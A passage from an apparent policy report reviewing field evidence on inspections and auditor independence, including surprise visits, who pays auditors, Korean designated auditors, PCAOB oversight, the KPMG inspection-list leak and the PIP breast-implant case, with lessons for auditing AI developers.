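Zou found no significant gap in pollution between days with and without measurement at sites that measured every third day, although he warns that some of these sites could still be gamed. The surest remedy is to measure every day, which cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, according to EPA figures from 1993. At an AI developer, usage logs could provide the equivalent of daily measurement.

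### After the inspectors leave

From late 2015 to 2017, China's central government sent environmental inspectors to every province in turn, for about a month each. Each province had at most six weeks' notice of its inspection, but the inspectors visited individual firms unannounced. In the working paper *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2020) tracked sulphur dioxide at the air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants in six provinces. They compared plants in the cities under inspection with plants elsewhere.

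Pollution fell by about a quarter while the inspectors were there and returned to its old level within months. About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke but are expensive to run. Nitrogen oxides, which roughly track how much electricity a plant generates, fell by only 3 to 7%, so Karplus and Wu concluded that plants had mainly switched on their scrubbers rather than generated less electricity. After the inspectors left, pollution rebounded fastest around state-owned plants that answered to the provincial or central government. City officials may have been reluctant to punish firms that outranked them.

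The plants returned to polluting even though the central government had access to the monitors' readings throughout and inspectors punished more than 29,000 companies. When the campaign began, nobody knew whether the inspectors would ever come back, so managers had little reason to keep paying to reduce emissions. An unannounced visit can change behaviour permanently only if people expect another one, or expect someone to act on the readings taken between visits.

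Other studies reached different conclusions about sulphur dioxide. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the improvement lasted after the inspectors left. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant fall in sulphur dioxide, though some other pollutants did decline. Karplus and Wu measured the air next to power plants, so their study is better evidence of what the plants did. However, the inspected cities differed from the others in ways that the researchers had to correct for statistically, and the disagreement between studies is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

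A US government shutdown that began in late 2018 sent nearly 600 EPA pollution inspectors home for more than a month. One of the researchers who studied the shutdown wrote in The Invading Sea that coal plants produced about 15 to 20% more particle pollution as soon as it began, and that pollution dropped when inspections resumed. The team used six years of data on more than 200 plants and adjusted for weather and power output, so a cold winter is an unlikely explanation. The possibility of a visit had apparently been restraining the operators. But the shutdown stopped every kind of inspection, so it can't show how much of that restraint came from surprise.

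The Maricopa data are the best field evidence here that giving notice can worsen behaviour between inspections as well as hide violations on the day. When inspectors returned in person after the scheduled video calls, they found 28% more violations than before the pandemic. Makofske interprets this as a loss of deterrence, with kitchens letting their standards slip when they no longer feared an unexpected visit. Hospitals and nursing homes were under exceptional strain in those years, which may explain part of the increase.

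### Foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects most American factories without notice but has given foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The FDA began piloting unannounced inspections of drug plants in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports 114 pilot inspections in India by May 2024, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced.

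The FDA's pilot was a chance to learn how much notice matters in a technically complex industry. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported that the agency planned a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), pressed the agency to design the pilot well. In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

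Four months later the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign makers of food, medicines and other medical products. It had not yet finished its pilot. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, later reported that the agency had completed only about 62% of the pilot's planned inspections.

In its announcement, the FDA argued that giving foreign firms weeks to prepare undermined its inspections. It added that inspectors had still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States. This comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of notice, because foreign plants may be worse, or the FDA may be more selective about which ones it visits. If anything, it suggests that many plants could not hide their problems even with a long warning. Fairness is a better argument for the change, because American competitors had no such warning.

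The FDA also said it would clarify its rules so that investigators refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. The stated aim was to protect the integrity of inspections, but the rule also helps keep their timing secret, because a company that arranges an inspector's travel knows when she will arrive.

Since then, unannounced inspections have become the norm. In *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, the FDA officials Elizabeth Miller and Lowell Zeta reported that the unannounced share of inspections rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal 2026 for the agency's India office, and from 19% to 61% for its China office.

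The percentages overstate the change in India. The office made 139 inspections in fiscal 2025 and 76 in the part of 2026 covered, and about 65 were unannounced in each period. The unannounced share rose because announced visits fell from about 74 to about 10, and part of that fall reflects the shorter period. In China, unannounced visits nearly doubled, from about 36 to about 70. Miller and Zeta do not report whether unannounced visits found more than announced ones.

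A shortage of inspectors could cancel the benefit of surprise, since deterrence also depends on how often inspectors come. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that the FDA made 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal 2023 than in 2019, partly because experienced investigators were leaving faster than it could replace them. One reason they left was constant travel. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that foreign food inspections had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, apart from the pandemic.

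The FDA ran a separate pilot with independent interpreters. It has attracted less attention, but it matters because an inspector who arrives unannounced still depends on the company for much of what she learns if she relies on the factory's interpreter. An auditor who needs an AI developer's engineers to explain its records is in a similar position.

### Surprise examinations of investment advisers

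A dishonest investment adviser could steal clients' money and send them false statements. In the United States, the custody rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally requires advisers with custody of clients' assets to undergo a surprise examination every year. An independent public accountant must verify the assets "by actual examination" on a date that the accountant chooses and does not disclose in advance (SEC, 2010).

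The examination takes place under a written agreement between the adviser and the accountant, so the adviser chooses the accountant, though not the date. The rule therefore has the drawbacks of the client-pays model even though the examination is a surprise.

Strict reporting duties limit the damage. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day and file a report within 120 days of the examination, according to Kreischer Miller's *Surprise Examinations and Other Key Aspects of the New SEC Custody Rules*. The one-day deadline leaves the adviser almost no time to negotiate over the wording, but it doesn't help if the accountant misses the discrepancy because she didn't look hard enough.

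It is hard to tell how much fraud the rule prevents. The SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 Supporting Statement* (2025) argues that the Commission would be less effective without the information the rule produces, and that clients use this information to monitor their advisers. These are reasons to have the rule, but they don't measure its effect on fraud. A count of reported discrepancies wouldn't measure it either, since a low count could mean that the examinations deter theft or that the accountants miss it. Backchecks on a random sample of examinations would at least show how much the accountants had missed.

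Under the custody rule, a separate custodian, such as a bank or broker, usually holds the assets, so the accountant can compare the adviser's books with records the adviser does not control. A cloud company that rents computers to an AI developer could play a similar role. If the developer agreed in advance, an auditor could obtain the cloud company's usage records on a day she chose and look for training runs or models missing from the developer's logs. This would not work for a developer that runs its models in its own data centres, because nobody else would hold a second set of records.

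## Field data on who chooses, pays and rotates the auditor

The Gujarat trial tested several safeguards for auditors' independence together, so it couldn't show which of them mattered most. Data from other industries can sometimes isolate the effect of one, such as changing who pays the auditor, though these changes weren't randomized.

### Who pays

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began to charge the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

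*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why the gap closed, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, according to Jiang and colleagues, enough to cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in large fees or whose issuers had the most to gain from a better rating. This pattern counts against an innocent explanation, such as better analysis funded by the new fees. But a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong,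 and Moody's is an imperfect benchmark because issuers were paying it throughout.

Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove every conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them buy riskier bonds while holding less capital. Having insurers pay for audits of AI developers could create the same conflict if regulators let insurers hold less capital after a favourable audit.

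Western brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories could not distort the results.

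Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5). The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and in most cases it seems to have chosen the audit firm too. This modest difference is therefore probably close to the effect of payment alone. Payment may matter much more when the company that pays can also hire a different auditor.

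The auditor's skill mattered at least as much. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. All-male teams reported 5 to 7% fewer violations than other teams. Unannounced audits found only about 0.2 more violations than audits with several weeks' notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures include only reported violations, so they don't measure how many violations every team missed.

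### What happens when auditors compete

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. A loyal customer also brings repair work worth far more than the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

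*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors.

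Bennett and colleagues did not observe any cheating directly, but other explanations fit the data poorly:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, were no more lenient when other garages were near. They had no customers to lose.
- Competition affected the results for cars built before 2001 but not for newer ones, which were harder to manipulate into passing.
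- Owners of luxury cars rarely shopped around, and competition did not make garages more lenient with them.

New garages responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they had to win customers quickly.

Lenient testing can also undermine stricter rules. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners were unlikely to have repaired that many cars so quickly, which suggests that the testing was lenient.

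The New York results matter for the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would choose among licensed assessors. Licensing more assessors to avoid a shortage could make them more lenient, because each new one would have no clients and much to gain from a reputation for leniency. A fixed fee wouldn't solve this, since the fee at New York's garages was also fixed. If the government assigned assessors to developers, it could license as many as it liked without making them compete to please developers.

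### South Korea's designated auditors

Under a South Korean law that took effect in November 2018, a company chooses its own auditor for six years and a government commission chooses one for the next three (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Introduces New Incentive Programs for Corporate Value-up Program*, 2024). The commission can also designate an auditor for a company that shows signs of trouble, such as three years of operating losses. By 2021, just over half of listed companies had a designated auditor (Asia Economy, *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*).

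Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly. Many of them estimate how much of a company's reported profit rests on its managers' judgement, because a firm auditor should limit flattering estimates. Studies of designation that use this and similar measures disagree:

- **No improvement.** Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, examined designation for selected companies. Audits of these companies were no better by four measures, including hours worked, when the regulator chose the auditor. Bae and his co-authors question whether a client's power to hire and fire threatens independence at all.
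- **Some improvement.** Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that under the newer six-plus-three system, designation went with better reporting. Their main measure was how far companies smoothed their profits from year to year.
- **More trust.** Between 1994 and 2002 investors responded more favourably to a company's profits if an assigned auditor had checked them, according to *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation*. For losses, the type of auditor made no significant difference. Investors may have been right to trust these auditors more, but their trust doesn't prove it.

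The Korean Accounting Association studied the reforms for the government and could not confirm a clear improvement in quality, Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reported. The association found that reporting improved mainly in the year before a designated auditor took over. An auditor who knows that another auditor will soon examine the same books has good reason to correct mistakes now. Korean companies argue that any change of auditor would have this effect, whoever chose the new one, and on this evidence they may be right.

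The effect on fees is much clearer. Between 2019 and 2020, as the six-plus-three system began, average fees at the companies it covered rose by 45%, while auditors' hours rose by only 19%. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting* (2025) found that fees fell again when the first group of companies regained their free choice in 2023, though by less at companies with an audit committee. Companies can't bargain over fees when they can't choose another auditor, so a regulator that assigns auditors to AI developers should set the fee as well.

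The Korean government has softened the system under pressure from companies. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Improve Accounting Rules to Enhance Transparency and Stability* (2023) noted that experts generally thought the reforms had made accounts more transparent, while companies doubted the benefits were worth the cost. Well-governed companies can now defer designation, and three won a three-year deferral in September 2025.

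A July 2026 proposal reported by Asia Economy is more promising. It would allow mid-sized audit firms with top marks for quality to be designated for large companies, which only the major firms can audit now. Random assignment protects auditors from displeased clients but doesn't reward them for good work. The proposal would reward them if better marks brought bigger clients.

### Who inspects the auditors

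In the United States, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 of these clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick most of the audits they examine by risk and a few at random, then check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the audit opinion. The large firms know that inspectors will come every year but not which audits they will pick, although KPMG once obtained that list in advance.

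If the auditor lacked sufficient evidence, the inspectors record a serious deficiency. The client's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Such an inspection checks the auditor's work but does not repeat the audit.

The best evidence that these inspections help comes from abroad. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the US, but some foreign governments have refused to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate profits less.

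The two groups of auditors had not differed before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the gap. Inspectors' access helped even in countries with their own audit regulator. However, governments that keep inspectors out may differ from the others in ways that also affect auditors, and auditors who issue more warnings are not necessarily more accurate.

The six largest firms improved markedly in the PCAOB's latest inspection results, published in August 2026. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

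| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. The combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) fell from 20% to 8% in a year, when the earlier trend pointed to 14–17%. The odds of so large a fall by chance are about 1 in 14,000.

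The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of that board's members since the start of President Trump's second term and has cut its budget. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report in private, so the board could have removed findings without outsiders knowing. The post acknowledges that this is speculation.

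Some evidence suggests that inspectors have not become more lenient. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the Big Four's deficiency rate at 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than it looks beside the figures since 2022. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, so they have not stopped criticising auditors. But the deficiency rate would fall whether auditors had improved or inspectors had become more lenient. Congress could find out which happened by asking for the findings that the board dropped from the drafts.

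The PCAOB is weaker than it was. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB completed 28 cases against auditors that year before its chair left in July, and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Canadian Accountant reported a 9% budget cut and a loss of about 5% of staff.

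The PCAOB's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 and plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In June the board proposed to scrap a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). On 2 November the SEC approved an amended quality control standard, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

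Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would need protection from the government as well as from the industry, for example through fixed terms for its board and a budget that its political overseers cannot easily cut.

### Skilled persons in British finance

A regulator can also have an outsider examine a single company. Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the country's two main financial regulators demand a report by a "skilled person", who usually comes from an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions. The company often picks the reviewer and signs the contract, but the regulator must approve the choice. Since 2013 the regulators have also been able to appoint the reviewer themselves. The company pays in both cases.

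One of the two, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), typically orders several dozen reviews a year. A narrow review may cost tens of thousands of pounds and a very large one several million.

The company pays the reviewer but has less influence over her than over an ordinary auditor, because the regulator defines the task, receives the report and can refuse to approve her next time.

These reports normally stay confidential. In 2014 the FCA commissioned one on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. It received the report in 2016 and published only a summary. A parliamentary committee released the full text in 2018.

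British regulators have ordered section 166 reviews for more than twenty years, but the case for them rests mainly on experience. Regulators order these reviews where they already suspect a problem, so a long list of findings doesn't show that the reviewers were independent. The FCA could test how the choice of reviewer affects independence by appointing the reviewer itself in a random half of cases and letting companies propose one in the rest. A second reviewer who didn't know how the first was chosen could then recheck a sample. The European Commission will face the same question when it starts to appoint experts to evaluate AI models, and it would be wise to keep records that allow a comparison.

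### Inspectors who never leave

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the largest American banks all year. The OCC normally moves the lead examiner to another bank after five years. Federal law also bars a senior examiner from working for a bank she has overseen until a year after she leaves the agency.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and has traditionally let them stay for up to seven years. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.70, the plant must give them an office free of charge and the same immediate access that regular employees have. It must also make sure its staff and contractors don't tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to.

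That last rule preserves some surprise even though everyone knows the inspectors work there, because staff at the front gate can't call the control room to say that an inspector is on the way. An equivalent rule for embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, would forbid the developer to warn its staff that an evaluator had opened their records or joined their discussion channel. The developer's security staff would still need to see who was reading what, but they could keep it to themselves.

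Nobody has randomly assigned resident examiners, so the best evidence concerns supervision in general. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff resigned instead of moving, and for a while the office carried out far fewer examinations. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the savings banks in that district then grew faster, bought riskier assets and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them went on to fail, and the failures cost more.

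The office moved for reasons unrelated to the banks' conduct, so this is persuasive evidence that supervision restrains risk. The size of the effect on failures is harder to estimate because falling oil prices hurt the same region a few years later. The study also can't show whether examiners need to be based permanently at the bank or could achieve as much with frequent visits.

A bank's rating also depends on who examines it. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a timetable that doesn't depend on a bank's condition. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge. More banks failed in states whose examiners were especially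 lenient compared with federal ones.

State examiners seem to have gone easier on banks partly out of concern for the local economy and partly because they had fewer resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the usual explanation, that examiners hope to work for a bank one day. Banning examiners from taking jobs in the industry would not address their concern for the local economy or their lack of resources. The finding is worrying for anyone who wants national governments to supervise frontier AI, because a government that sees its developers as national champions may be lenient for much the same reason as a state that wants its local banks to keep lending.

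### Familiarity and capture

An auditor who keeps returning to the same site learns where to look, but she also gets to know the people she reports on. The studies of factories and bonds suggest that this familiarity makes auditors more lenient. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the same factory before. That reduction is small, and some of it may reflect better judgement about which violations were worth reporting.

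The evidence from credit ratings is harder to explain away because it includes whether the companies later defaulted. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to press it for a higher rating. Investors apparently noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than their ratings suggested.

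By contrast, Short and colleagues found that auditors with more years at the firm reported more violations, although each extra year made less difference. *Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy* examined a Korean rule that forced companies to change audit firms. It found that companies had reported more cautiously under an earlier rule that required a change only of the partner in charge, and that caution increased the longer an auditor had served.

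General auditing experience clearly helps, while long acquaintance with one client has mixed effects. This favours rotating individuals but keeping the same organisation, as the OCC and NRC do. The evidence doesn't show how long each person should stay. The five-year and seven-year limits look like reasonable guesses, and the right length depends on how long the job takes to learn. If an evaluator needs six months to understand how an AI developer works, she spends half of a one-year term learning, but only a tenth of a five-year term.

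Rotation would be harder to arrange in AI than in banking, because developers fear that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. Banks accept that risk with government examiners, who face criminal penalties if they disclose confidential information. Private evaluators could do other work between developers, or a second team could visit once a year to recheck a sample of the resident team's conclusions. Expecting that check would give the resident team a reason to be careful, as an upcoming handover seems to have done for Korean auditors.

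### Good evidence and custom

| Safeguard | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited company pays | Good: bonds and factories point the same way | The effect of payment alone may be modest |
| Auditors don't compete for the company's favour | Good: New York garages | Whether it holds as strongly where prices vary |
| The regulator assigns the auditor | Mixed for quality, clear for higher fees | Whether replacement alone would do as much |
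| Someone inspects the auditors | Fairly good: foreign auditors of US-listed companies | How well it survives political pressure |
| Regular supervision by officials | Good: savings banks | Whether examiners need to be resident |
| Individual auditors rotate | Moderate: small benefits, some loss of knowledge | The right length of stay |
| Whole audit firms rotate | Weak and mixed | Whether the cost is worthwhile |
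| The regulator commissions a skilled person | Mostly custom | Whether it matters who picks the reviewer |
| Examiners wait before joining the industry | Mostly custom | Whether hopes of a job cause leniency at all |
| Nobody announces the inspector's arrival | Custom | How much staff would change if warned |

A regulator shouldn't dismiss a safeguard just because it rests on custom. Forbidding staff to announce an inspector's arrival has almost no downside, so a plausible reason is enough to adopt the rule. Replacing a developer's entire audit team every few years would lose scarce knowledge, so a regulator should want much better evidence before requiring it.

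## Cases in which audits failed or were forewarned

Officials investigating a failed audit can demand emails and take testimony, so they often learn what people did when the inspector came, which inspection statistics rarely show. But these investigations can't show how often audits fail, because a failed audit attracts attention when an aeroplane crashes or an implant ruptures, while nobody investigates a crash that an inspector prevented. The list of scandals might look much the same whether audits prevented nine disasters in ten or only one in ten. The five cases here are therefore better evidence of how audits go wrong than of whether they are worth having.

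### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

KPMG was eager to know in advance which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013 (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. These figures come from the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement in which the firm admitted the facts.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect the firm for the PCAOB and took the regulator's confidential plans with him. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his "paycheck came from". KPMG does not seem to have changed any files that year, because it had already locked nearly all of them.

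The next list reached KPMG early enough for it to revise its audit files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. At the time, firms had 45 days after issuing an audit report to finish assembling their files, and that period had not yet ended for these audits. KPMG's national office reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. To hide the reason, one partner told the audit teams that the review was part of a routine programme covering 35 banks.

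Better files could change the result because PCAOB inspectors have little other evidence. They see the papers the auditor kept and the client's public statements, but not the client's own books, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). In 2016 the inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had long been a weak area, and they picked out two of the reviewed audits as successes to learn from.

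After KPMG disclosed the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. Comparing these with the forewarned inspections is close to a direct test of advance warning. The numbers are small, and inspectors who had just been deceived may have looked harder, but the gap is much wider than in most field studies of advance notice. KPMG's partners knew exactly which files to improve and had weeks to do it.

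The scheme ended in 2017, after Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. Sweet warned one partner about an inspection in a way that made her suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire a consultant to review its ethics controls. KPMG paid the consultant but could not dismiss him without the approval of the SEC's staff, and he could not work for the firm for two years afterwards. These terms would suit an AI auditor too. The settlement also required 12 hours of ethics training a year, which may have been a weak remedy, because KPMG's auditors had been sharing answers to training exams, including exams on training that the SEC had ordered in 2017. Some had altered a web link so that they could pass with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

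The change to the filing deadline was more practical. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days, and the PCAOB has cut the limit for all firms from 45 days to 14, partly to leave less time for improper alterations (Federal Register, 2024). A 14-day limit would probably have closed most of the files before Wada's call in 2016, since large American companies usually publish their accounts by early March. It would not have helped in 2017, because the list arrived while the audits were still under way.

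After an appeals court ruled in 2022 that confidential regulatory information was not "property" under the wire fraud law, courts threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty. The government dropped its cases against the other two defendants, including Wada, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). One of the four had already served eight months in prison. A law that provides for surprise inspections of AI developers should therefore make it a specific offence to leak or obtain the inspection schedule.

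It is hard to tell whether the reforms improved KPMG's audits. Its inspection results have improved greatly, even among audits that the PCAOB did not select for their risk. Four of those were deficient in 2023 and none in 2025. But the PCAOB warns against comparing years, and CLS Blue Sky Blog raised the suspicion that inspectors have become more lenient, which applies to KPMG as much as to its competitors.

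The close ties that made the leak possible are hard to remove. In 2019, more than 40% of the PCAOB's staff had previously worked for one of the four biggest audit firms, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*. An expert who evaluates AI models for the European Commission and then joins a developer could likewise take the test plans with her.

### PIP's breast implants

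Between 2001 and 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million breast implants filled with substandard gel. Under EU law, PIP had to choose a private certifier, called a "notified body", to approve its quality system and check that the company followed it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. It told TÜV that it used an approved silicone, but it filled many of its implants with industrial silicone.

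TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* counts 13 checks between 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory after noticing an unexplained rise in the rupture rate of PIP's implants, as the government told the Assemblée nationale.

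Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. EU law already allowed certifiers to visit unannounced and test products. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU court whether TÜV had been obliged to do so.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a certifier had no general duty to carry out unannounced inspections, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The court added that certification exists to protect patients, and left damages to national law.

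TÜV's liability therefore depended on what it could have noticed. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that PIP had ordered too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and that this obvious anomaly justified an unannounced visit. The mismatch went back to 2002, according to a later ruling described in Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024).

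The German and French courts gave different accounts of what TÜV had read. According to the facts the German court sent to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV had never consulted PIP's business records, but the French court wrote that TÜV's auditors admitted checking the purchasing accounts. If the French court is right, the auditors had half of the evidence on an announced visit and never compared it with production, which an unannounced visit would not have prevented.

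French courts have issued conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation sent the case to Paris for a new hearing, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). Two appeal courts ruled against TÜV in 2021. The court in Aix-en-Provence awarded damages to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris court found TÜV negligent in a case that involved 2,700 women, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021).

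In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled again, accepting that TÜV had been negligent but rejecting some of the lower courts' reasoning. For example, it faulted one court for deciding that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006 (Cour de cassation). Because the ruling was mixed, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* could report that it had confirmed TÜV's liability for good, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) could emphasise that it had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon. In two rulings in 2024 the court again held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

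TÜV replies that PIP deceived it with false documents, and that its job was to check procedures, not to test implants. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV's defence is good against a charge of dishonesty but weaker against one of carelessness, because an audit adds little if it works only when the client tells the truth.

The European Commission had recommended unannounced audits of device makers in 2013, but the Schmitt ruling left certifiers unsure whether they still needed to make them, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*. Seven weeks later the EU adopted Regulation 2017/745, which requires such audits for all but the lowest-risk devices. Since May 2021 certifiers have had to audit each maker unannounced at least once every five years, at random and on a schedule they keep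 secret. During the audit they must test a sample of products or of material from the production line.

The testing is at least as important as the surprise, because an auditor who analyses the gel does not have to trust the maker's paperwork. However, a company that committed fraud for as long as PIP did might face only one or two of these audits, and manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Audit reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether audits under the rule have caught anyone.

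The equivalent check at an AI developer would compare the computing power it bought with the amount its declared training runs and products used.

### A warning from the mine gate

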